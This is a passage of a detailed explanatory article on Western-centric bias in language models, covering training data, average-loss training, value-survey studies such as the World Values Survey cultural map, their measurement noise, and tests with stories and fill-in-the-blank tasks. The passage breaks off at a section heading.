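# Western-centric bias in language models, and targeted sampling and distributionally robust optimisation as remedies

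## What is Western-centric bias, and how could training data cause it?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Western-centric bias is the tendency of such models to answer as though the person asking lived in the United States or Western Europe, even when nothing in the question suggests this. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, what colour a pumpkin is. They asked in Japanese, and it answered orange. Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, and GPT-4o answered green once the question mentioned Japan.

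This tendency is called the Western default for short. The usual explanation is that most of the text used to train models comes from the West, especially the United States. If that is right, changing the data, or how much each part of it counts, should help. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) reports that Hershcovich and colleagues argued for both in 2022. They proposed targeted sampling, which means choosing what data to collect, or how often to use it, so that badly served groups count for more. They also proposed distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to keep its error low on the worst of several possible data mixes instead of on average.

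Many papers call the over-represented populations WEIRD, a label from psychology that stands for Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic. *LUCid* (2026) reports that when models were given questions whose answers depend on location, and no facts about the user, they mostly answered for a Western setting instead of asking where the user was.

### What counts as the bias

The literature often runs together three problems that probably need different repairs: missing knowledge, unused knowledge and one-sided values.

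A model may lack the facts. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) tested older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on factual questions about nations and found them more accurate in English, German, Spanish and Russian than in Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. Counting Russian as Western shows how loosely the field defines the term. The languages in the training data explained only part of the gap in accuracy.

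The pumpkin answer is a different failure, because GPT-4o had learned the fact but did not use it. Veselovsky and colleagues measured this failure in seven models, using Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. They compared each model's accuracy on English questions that began with "I live in" and the country's name with its accuracy on the same questions in the local language without that statement. Accuracy was usually more than 10 percentage points higher on the English questions. The gap was 35 points for the version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 22 points for the version with 27 billion.

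*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split as one between capability, which is what a model can answer, and propensity, which is what it assumes when the question doesn't specify a place. One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date of the American one. Across the 32 models tested, 6.5% of responses replaced the local answer with the American one in this way, and 17.5% gave the correct local answer but added the American one unprompted. An answer that matches the American one can still be correct. For example, the legal drinking age is 21 in Indonesia too. The paper's measure therefore subtracts the rate at which local and American answers happen to agree.

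The bias also appears in the advice models give. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on everyday situations from 75 countries, such as whether a host should open a gift at once. When the prompt named no country, the models' advice fitted the local norm 22 to 26 points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the rest. Naming the country cut the gap to 7 to 9 points, which suggests that the models already contained much of the knowledge about local norms. With the country named, the models picked the right one of two options 76% to 87% of the time, but their own written advice fitted the norm only 58% to 75% of the time, so multiple-choice scores probably overstate how well their advice fits local norms.

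Values are separate from factual knowledge, since a question such as whether divorce is acceptable has no factual answer. A model could score perfectly on facts about Egypt and still give moral advice that few Egyptians would accept. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) defines the target as matching "the distribution of value-grounded judgments within a target cultural community". Matching the distribution matters because people within a community disagree, so one typical answer per country would misrepresent many of them. Most evidence on values comes from opinion surveys, which have problems of their own.

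All of this work measures culture indirectly. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture. Researchers used region as a stand-in in 37 papers, language in 35 and both in 17. Survey answers are another common stand-in. Each of these is crude. French, for instance, is an official language in 29 countries, which have different laws and emergency numbers. Researchers usually end up comparing countries, languages or demographic categories, which the technical literature calls groups.

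"Bias" is often just as vague. Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, read 20 papers from 2025. A quarter gave no concrete definition of the bias they measured, and only 45% gave a clear reason for calling the behaviour bias. The sample is small and had a single reader, but the omission matters because leaning towards one culture is not automatically a fault. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, point out that users sometimes need an answer from a particular culture's point of view. For example, an answer that assumes an Indian setting suits someone in Mumbai. The Western default is a problem when it gives people outside the West answers that assume a Western setting.

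### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each next token (a word or part of one). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of training a model at the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, including some instruction data, and then a stage on long documents. These stages took about 47 of the 56 days of training for the larger version. They produce a base model, which can continue a text but has had little practice at following requests. The text is lopsided. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) reports that English made up roughly 93% of the training data for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2, both now old models, compared with 50% to 60%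 of the web. It also reports that, across six pretraining collections, the American form accounted for 73% to 87% of the words that American and British writers spell differently. Spelling is only a rough guide to where a text comes from, and weak evidence of its values.

The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers train the base model further on example requests paired with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. This stage uses far less data, and that data is even narrower in language. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) describes the datasets as almost entirely English. Whoever writes the example answers has to decide what an unspecified user probably wants, so a few writers' assumptions could have a large effect.

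Preference tuning then uses human judgements of which of two answers is better. In one version, developers train a reward model on these judgements to score answers, then adjust the language model until its answers score higher. Another version, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the language model on the judged pairs without a reward model. Olmo 3 uses the direct method, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Apertus 1.5, another open model, used the reverse order, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). If the judges share a background, the model can learn their tastes at this stage. Nayeem and Rafiei found that American forms made up 81% of the matched words in public preference, reward and safety data, compared with 76% in the main instruction-tuning sets.

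### What average-loss training does with a majority

Pretraining and instruction tuning normally minimise the mean error over all examples. This is average-loss training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, which Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, write as an expected value. Over a training set of $n$ examples it becomes

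$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the preceding text, $y_i$ is the token that actually came next, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gave to that token. The loss is zero when the probability was 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0. Now sort the examples by group. If group $g$ supplies a share $\pi_g$ of them and has a mean loss of $L_g$, the same quantity is

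$$L(\theta) = \sum_g \pi_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

So a group's weight in training equals its share of the text, regardless of its share of the world's people or of the model's users.

Suppose that some question has answer A in 95% of the training text, all from a majority group, and answer B in the other 5%, all from a minority group. Nothing in the surrounding words shows which group is writing. If the model gives A probability $p$, its average loss is $-0.95\log_2 p - 0.05\log_2(1-p)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.95/p = 0.05/(1-p)$, so the best value is $p = 0.95$. Losses here are in bits:

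| Probability given to A | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the optimum, the minority's loss is nearly sixty times the majority's. Minimising the worst-served group's loss instead would lead to 0.5, which greatly reduces the minority's loss but more than triples the average loss.

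In a sense the model at 0.95 has no bias, since it reproduces the proportions in its data. The distortion comes when the system has to pick one answer. If it always outputs the most likely answer, A, a 95% majority in the text becomes 100% of outputs, and so would a 55% majority. Drawing answers at random according to their probabilities would keep B at one in twenty. Many systems draw at a lower "temperature", a setting that favours likely answers, and at a temperature of 0.5 B's share falls to about one in 360. Arif and colleagues always took the most likely output, which is a sensible way to make a test repeatable, but their results don't show how far the leading answer was ahead.

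The conflict disappears if the prompt identifies the group. The same average-loss training can then learn A for one kind of prompt and B for the other, and drive both losses towards zero. Partial clues fall in between. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, describe the ideal answer as an average over the backgrounds a user might have:

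$$P(y \mid X) = \sum_b P(y \mid X, b)\,P(b \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the conversation, $b$ is a possible background and $y$ is an answer. With no clues, A gets a probability of 0.95, from the 95/5 split. A clue more than 19 times as common in the minority's text as in the majority's makes the minority background more likely, and the top answer switches to B. Veselovsky and colleagues observed something like this. When they put one culturally specific word before a question, such as a local dish or currency, the gap shrank dramatically. The language of a question can also be a clue. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), questions in Chinese that named no country reliably got answers about China's institutions.

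But real models fall well short of the ideal. GPT-4o answered orange even though the pumpkin question was in Japanese, a strong clue. Miao and colleagues tested several open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on conversations containing hints of the user's country, such as a local shop. Given two hints, the best model of each family almost always named the right country, but chose that country's units of measurement much less often. Telling models to work out the user's background first largely closed this gap, except in the smaller models.

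One of their results also counts against the idea that models simply default to whatever is most common online. With no hints, the models often did not guess a country, and those that did mostly guessed the United States. Yet they answered in metric units, even though about 70% of the speed units in a large sample of web text were imperial.

Labelling training text by place might help models use clues about place. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained small models from scratch on English-language news, some with each article's web address, country and continent attached and some without. At test time, they told every model the country, asked the same question about two countries with different answers, and counted how often the model's preference switched correctly. At 3 billion parameters, training with labels raised this rate only from 21.4% to 24.1%. Leaving a continent's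 news out of training made models worse at predicting that news, and labels did not make up for the missing data.

A model can fail to learn facts in its training data if they make up too small a share of it. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied the biographies' share of the mix. At a 20% share, a model with 70 million parameters remembered almost none of them, even after seeing each about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters remembered almost none at a 30% share but reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Their explanation is that a model with limited capacity stores whatever lowers the average loss most, which leaves out rare facts. These thresholds should not be applied to today's far larger models, because the critical share falls as models grow. But the mechanism would apply to any group whose facts appear rarely enough.

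Majority data should therefore influence a model's answers most when the prompt gives no sign of who is asking, or when the training data contains too little of a group's own text for the model to learn that group's answers. Naming the country in the prompt can supply missing context, but if the model never learned the relevant fact, developers would have to change the training data or how much weight training gives it.

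## What do value surveys show, and how reliable are they?

To measure a model's values, researchers give it surveys written for people and check which country's answers are closest to the model's. The method requires few resources and covers many countries. But it treats a model like a survey respondent, and much of the disagreement about the results is about whether that makes sense.

### How a survey becomes a map

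Most of this work uses the World Values Survey, in which interviewers question representative samples of adults, usually at home, about religion, family, politics and trust. The survey has reached 120 countries and territories, which hold over 90% of the world's population. The survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) reduces the differences between countries to two dimensions, using Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's method. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mainly reflects how much religion, traditional family values and authority matter to people. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include gender equality, environmental protection and tolerance of foreigners and of gay people.

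Answers to ten questions determine a country's place. The questions cover how happy people are, whether they think most people can be trusted, whether they think more respect for authority would be good, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is in their lives, how justifiable they consider homosexuality and abortion, how proud they are of their nationality, what goals they think their country should pursue, and what qualities they think children should learn.

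Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put these questions to OpenAI's models. Each prompt began "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", followed by the question and an instruction to give only a score or an option. The researchers tried ten versions of the opening sentence, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", and always took the model's most likely answer. They then scored the answers as the map's makers score a person's. If $x_j$ is the answer to question $j$, coded as a number, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of human answers to it, then

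$$z_j = \frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad s_k = \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_{kj}\, z_j$$

gives a score $s_1$ for the self-expression axis and $s_2$ for the secular axis. The weights $w_{kj}$ come from principal component analysis, a technique that looks for the few weighted sums that keep as much as possible of the variation in the data. These two sums keep 39% of the variation in people's answers, so the map discards more than half of it. A final rescaling gives the coordinates:

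$$X = 1.81\,s_1 + 0.38, \qquad Y = 1.61\,s_2 - 0.01$$

A country's point is the average of its respondents' points. Tao and colleagues measured a model's bias as the straight-line distance between the model's point and the country's. A model that gave the average human answer to every question would be at (0.38, −0.01), close to the centre.

A country's point on the map averages the answers of many people who disagree, while a model's point averages ten sets of answers that may be almost the same. A single person with consistently liberal views could land well outside the range of national averages. So a long distance on the map may mean that a model has unusual values, or just that its answers resemble one person's rather than a national average.

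### What the first studies found

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, avoided part of this problem by comparing whole distributions of answers. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 of them from the World Values Survey and the rest from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. For each question they recorded the probability $P$ that the model gave to each option and the share $Q$ of a country's respondents who chose it. The similarity of the two is

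$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

where $D(P\,\|\,M)$ is the extra cross-entropy from predicting answers with $M$ when they really follow $P$. With logarithms to base 2, the score is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap at all. The researchers averaged it over all questions for each country.

The study tested one model, from Anthropic. Most of its pretraining text was in English, and the judgements used for its preference tuning came mostly from North Americans. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

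A model's answers can be closer to one country's than to any other's and still differ greatly from them, as one of their examples shows. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If those were the only two possible answers, the model's similarity to Americans would be about 0.55, which is higher than its similarity to Russians (about 0.22) but lower than the similarity between Americans and Russians (about 0.63).

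Durmus and colleagues also asked the model how someone from a particular country would answer. Its answers moved towards those of people in that country, but sometimes much too far. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, and 42% said it was acceptable. When the model answered as a Russian would, the figures were 73.9% and 0.5%. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

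In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared an unspecified OpenAI GPT model with 94,278 people in 65 nations, using 262 variables from the World Values Survey. They drew 1,000 answers per question from the model to imitate a national sample. The model's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay and furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The researchers also gave each nation a similarity score by correlating the model's answers with that nation's average answers. Across the 49 nations with data, these scores had a correlation of −0.70 with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, so the model's answers tended to be less similar to those of nations culturally further from the United States.

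Similarity was even more strongly correlated with national income per person and the Human Development Index, at 0.85 for each. Atari and colleagues took this as further evidence of a WEIRD bias. But Western countries also tend to be rich, so these correlations don't show how much of the pattern is due to being Western and how much to being rich. The model was also an outlier among all the human populations, including Western ones, on two of the main dimensions in the data.

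The same study also used a task that does not ask about values. Given three words such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD countries tend to pair "hair" with "beard", because they belong to the same category. People elsewhere are more likely to pair "hair" with "shampoo", because shampoo is used on hair. Across 20 such triads, the model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. An opinion survey can't show whether a model leans towards the West only on politically sensitive questions, where developers have shaped its answers most deliberately. The triads help to test this because developers probably haven't trained the model in how to answer them.

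Tao and colleagues introduced the cultural map to this research. The final version of their paper, from 2024, compares five OpenAI models with 107 countries and territories. When the prompt named no country, all five models gave answers most like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. On the map, GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models' scores were close together on the self-expression axis but differed on the secular axis, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average.

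The paper is best known for testing cultural prompting, which means telling the model in the prompt which country or culture to answer for. Tao and colleagues changed the opening sentence to describe an "average human being" born and living in a given country, and repeated the survey for each of the 107 countries.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries with a closer match |
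|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

For the three later models, naming the country improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries. The average distances are more informative than these percentages, because GPT-3 improved for 80% of countries but only slightly. For GPT-4o, the distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance to some countries that had been close rose sharply. Finland went from 0.20 to 2.43 and Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. Taiwan, which had not been close, went from 2.40 to 3.94. Tao and colleagues don't explain these failures. The model may have exaggerated, given what happened when Anthropic's model answered for a Russian.

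The pattern extends beyond OpenAI's models. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, including Llama 4 and Gemma 3. They again found a Western skew and a benefit from naming a country in the prompt. Software that searches for better prompts often brought the models' answers even closer to those of the named country.

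### Can models judge other countries' morals?

Cultural prompting works only as well as the model represents the country in question. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, March 2026), Aliah Zewail and three colleagues asked models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (fair reward for merit), loyalty, authority and purity. They then compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people in those countries.

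GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o overestimated how much people in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, cared about morality overall, and underestimated it for non-Western countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass, and the results reveal a key blind spot*, reports that the errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Similar tests covered Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. All the models tested were old by the time the paper came out.

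Two of the paper's checks make the result more convincing. According to Dolan, the researchers collected new answers from 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, using surveys in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. They then prompted the models in the same languages, and the models still underestimated non-Western moral concern. A different questionnaire, which treats morality as a set of strategies for cooperation and had data from 63 countries, showed the same pattern. The main weakness is that the original participants answered online, so they were probably better educated and more connected than their compatriots, and the researchers adjusted only for age and sex.

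In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) reached a compatible result with a related questionnaire in 19 cultural contexts. The models understated the moral differences between cultures.

These findings are hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's success on Jordan, which is in the region where Zewail and colleagues found the largest errors. The two studies used different questions, and that may fully explain the discrepancy. But errors can also cancel out on the map, because it reduces ten answers to two numbers. A model's answers could be too religious on one question and too permissive on another and still give it the correct position. A small distance on the map is therefore weak evidence that the model's answers match Jordanians' views on any particular issue.

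### How much of a model's position is noise?

People's answers to a survey shift with its wording, and models' answers shift a great deal. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five of the best models then available, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' human answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

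They found similar instability in a simulated hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models rated the two versions. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions tested. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements.

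Mazeika and colleagues forced GPT-4o to choose between pairs of outcomes and reported that it valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The forced choices might still reveal a weak tendency, but they can't show that the model would act on it when it could express no preference.

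Their results on cultural prompting look much worse than those of Tao and colleagues. They asked models to answer for each of 15 countries and compared the answers with people's on all 180 questions, without reducing them to two dimensions. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' human answers were from one another. When software optimised the prompts using example answers, the ratio was still 1.94. The comparison probably exaggerates the failure, because a model's single answer is often extreme, while national averages rarely are. Even so, the results are consistent with the suspicion that the map makes cultural prompting look more successful than it is.

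Some of Khan and colleagues' findings are not specific to models. When they grouped countries by only one or two cultural dimensions, the groups barely matched those based on all six, in the human data as well as the models' responses. They did not give people the reworded questions, so the study doesn't establish that models are less consistent than people. They also warn against reading their results as proof that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

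Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the noise in the cultural map itself. They gave its ten questions to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open-weight models from the United States, Europe and China. For each model $m$ and question $q$ they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

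The first term, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, is the standard deviation of the model's answers when the same prompt runs ten times with different random seeds. The second, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$, is the standard deviation across 30 prompts: ten descriptions of the respondent, each in a standard, a friendly and a combative tone. The denominator is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to the question. For example, GPT-4o's answers on what goals a country should pursue had a seed deviation of 0.42 and a prompt deviation of 1.14, while the standard deviation between models was 0.67. The ratio of noise to signal was therefore about 2.3.

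Three of the 120 model-question pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the other 117, or 42%, and exceeded 2 for 14. The positions below are averages over the ten prompts in the standard tone.

| Model | Self-expression axis | Secular axis | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
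| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi 6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | could not be placed | could not be placed | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT 7B | could not be placed | could not be placed | 4 of 9 |

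The denominator's name, "cultural signal", is misleading because it measures differences between models, not countries. If all 12 models gave the same strongly Western answer, the signal would be zero and the ratio infinite, although the bias would be obvious. A high ratio therefore means that the survey results don't reliably distinguish the models on that question, but the models may still share a bias. The ratio also describes a single run of the survey, and averaging over many prompts, as Tao and colleagues did, removes some of the noise.

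Averaging over similar prompts does not remove the effect of tone, which shifts all of them together. The friendly prompts contained phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative ones told the model to be direct or frank. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.4 units on the map, about the average distance between GPT-4o and the countries in Tao and colleagues' results, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by at most 0.11. On average, both tones moved models further towards self-expression and secular values rather than back towards the centre.

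Low ratios can mislead too. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the 12 models, had a ratio of 0.57 on whether homosexuality is justifiable, yet 25 of 29 reworded prompts produced a different answer from the first prompt. The ratio was low because the models differed so much on this question. Claude's ratios are also minimum estimates, because Anthropic does not let users set a seed and Claude's seed deviation was therefore zero on every question.

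### Does the bias come from the questionnaire?

All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in the self-expression half of the map. Average human answers would land just inside this half, at 0.38, and every model was well past that point. Four of the ten models came from Chinese developers.

Nguyen and Ahmad also conclude that the Western lean reflects the survey, as researchers have given it to models, more than the training data. They reason that if the data caused the lean, models built for non-Western users should move towards those users' values. But the three Qwen2.5 models, whose training data included a large share of Chinese text, stayed in the self-expression half, and AceGPT, which its developers adapted to Arabic, did not move towards Arab countries.

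AceGPT adds little to this argument. It refused the question about national pride under all 30 prompts, and other questions under some of them, so it can't be placed on the map. Filling in the missing answer with the middle of the scale puts it at roughly (0.5, 1.5), near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, but Nguyen and Ahmad present this only as an illustration. The answers it did give were erratic. On the importance of God, five valid answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation of 4.67, close to the largest possible on a scale from 1 to 10. Such inconsistent answers provide no evidence for or against an effect of Arabic training data. AceGPT's Arabic training also followed earlier training that may have been as lopsided as any other model's.

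The Qwen models are better evidence, but the study did not measure how much of their training text was Chinese or what values that text expressed. It also asked every question in English, which could matter because the language of a question can be a clue to the user's country. But changing the language seems to help little with values. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions and Zewail and colleagues used local-language prompts, but neither change removed the lean. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked a multilingual model for civic and moral judgements in several languages, and its answers still matched those of WEIRD countries best. English prompts are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

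Other features of a questionnaire can create a false resemblance. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) used a different survey, developed by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, and found that models' answers for all countries bunched near the middle of the scale. A model that always answers near the middle will look closest to countries with moderate averages, whatever text it was trained on. But this does not explain the cultural map, because GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini all gave the maximum score of 10 when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable.

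The Western lean also appears when models are tested on questions other than the ten used for the cultural map. Atari and colleagues found it with 262 variables and with word triads, and Durmus and colleagues found it with more than 2,000 questions, mostly from another survey. These tests share some weaknesses, including short answers and older models, but they don't depend on the map. Training is therefore a more likely source of the lean than the map's choice of questions. The pretraining text is not necessarily responsible, because preference tuning could also teach a model to give tolerant answers. To separate these causes, researchers would have to change the training and keep the survey fixed.

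The models also have less in common than the word "Western" suggests. Nguyen and Ahmad's models ranged from −1.72 to 3.96 on the secular axis, with no common direction, and Tao and colleagues also found no common direction among OpenAI's models. The models share a lean towards self-expression, meaning tolerance, gender equality and personal freedom. Several studies also found this lean close to opinion in parts of South America, especially Uruguay.

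The positions of individual models are much less reliable. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini come from the same developer and answered the same prompts, yet they were about three units apart, further than GPT-4o was from the average country. A different tone or a reworded question can change which country a model is closest to. The surveys are evidence that GPT-4o's answers lean towards self-expression, but not that it has the same values as people in Finland.

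## Does the bias appear in ordinary tasks such as stories, rankings and writing help?

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for a story, a recommendation or help with an email than to ask it to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10. A Western default could be harder to notice in these everyday requests because they don't mention culture.

### Filling in a missing word

Having a model fill in a missing word can reveal its defaults without asking for its opinions. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) used this method in Arabic. Its dataset, CAMeL, contains 20,368 Arab and Western names of people, foods, drinks, clothes, cities, authors, places of worship and sports clubs. It also contains 628 sentences made by removing such names from real Twitter posts. Of these, 250 suit only an Arab answer. In one, for example, the writer praises their own Arab cooking and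 then says what they made that day. The other 378 suit either an Arab or a Western answer.

Take a sentence $c$ with Arab candidates $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and Western candidates $b_1, \dots, b_M$. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the Western candidate the higher probability:

$$\mathrm{CBS}(c) = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[P(b_j \mid c) > P(a_i \mid c)\big]$$

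The term in the sum is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. With 50 candidates of each kind, one sentence yields 2,500 comparisons. On sentences that suit only an Arab answer, the score should be close to 0%. A model whose probabilities were unrelated to culture would score about 50%.

The 16 models, all now old, mostly scored 40% to 60% on these sentences, about the same as on the neutral ones. They made little use of the context, rather than strongly favouring the West. Some of the resulting errors were still jarring, such as suggesting alcohol in a sentence that mentioned Islamic prayer.

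Models trained only on Arabic text also had high scores, although most multilingual models scored higher. One likely reason is that a lot of Arabic text is about Western subjects. Naous and colleagues trained simple models, which only count short sequences of words, on six collections of Arabic text. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia had the most Western bias, and those trained on local news and tweets had the least. Adding more text in a language therefore won't necessarily teach a model much about the people who speak it.

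*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. The researchers tested four open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Aya Expanse 32B and Gemma 3 27B. Where only an Asian answer fitted, the Western candidate usually won 30% to 40% of the comparisons, although the researchers had expected 5% at most. Scores on neutral sentences were only slightly higher, which again suggests that context made little difference. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

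These lower scores don't prove that models have improved since CAMeL, because the languages and scoring differ. When a name has several tokens, CAMeL averages their probabilities, while Camellia multiplies them, which penalises long names. Western names are often longer than local ones in Chinese and Japanese, so multiplying may hide some of the bias.

Camellia's other tests found no general advantage for the West. Earlier tests in Arabic had found that nearly all models were more likely to misread a sentence as negative if it contained an Arab name, food or place. In the Asian languages, Llama and Gemma generally made this mistake more often with Western names, foods and places. The models were also usually better at picking out Asian names from a long paragraph than Western ones, although Llama and Qwen were better with Western names in Vietnamese and Urdu.

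### Stories

The Arabic study also asked GPT-4 and other models for stories about a character with a given name. Only the name changed, but "poor" appeared more often in stories about Arab characters and "wealthy" more often in stories about Western ones. Many of the Arab characters came from "a poor and modest family". The bias was in what the models associated with Arab names, since they had recognised the names as Arab.

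*Fabula* (2026) describes the development of a storytelling tool with professional writers, several of whom complained about the characters it produced by default. One had deliberately avoided describing a character and got "a 40 something white male". Others reported "Caucasian western culture names" and characters who were all white and middle class. These remarks don't show how often this happens, but they come from the writers' own work with the tool rather than from a researcher's test questions.

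Naming a nationality in the prompt does not necessarily solve the problem. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to generate 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries, with prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". The stories were homogeneous and relied on cultural stereotypes. A story can have local names and food but the same plot as stories about other countries, and shared plots are difficult to measure. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) compares children's stories by the word sequences they share, which can miss the same plot told in different words.

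### Ranking places

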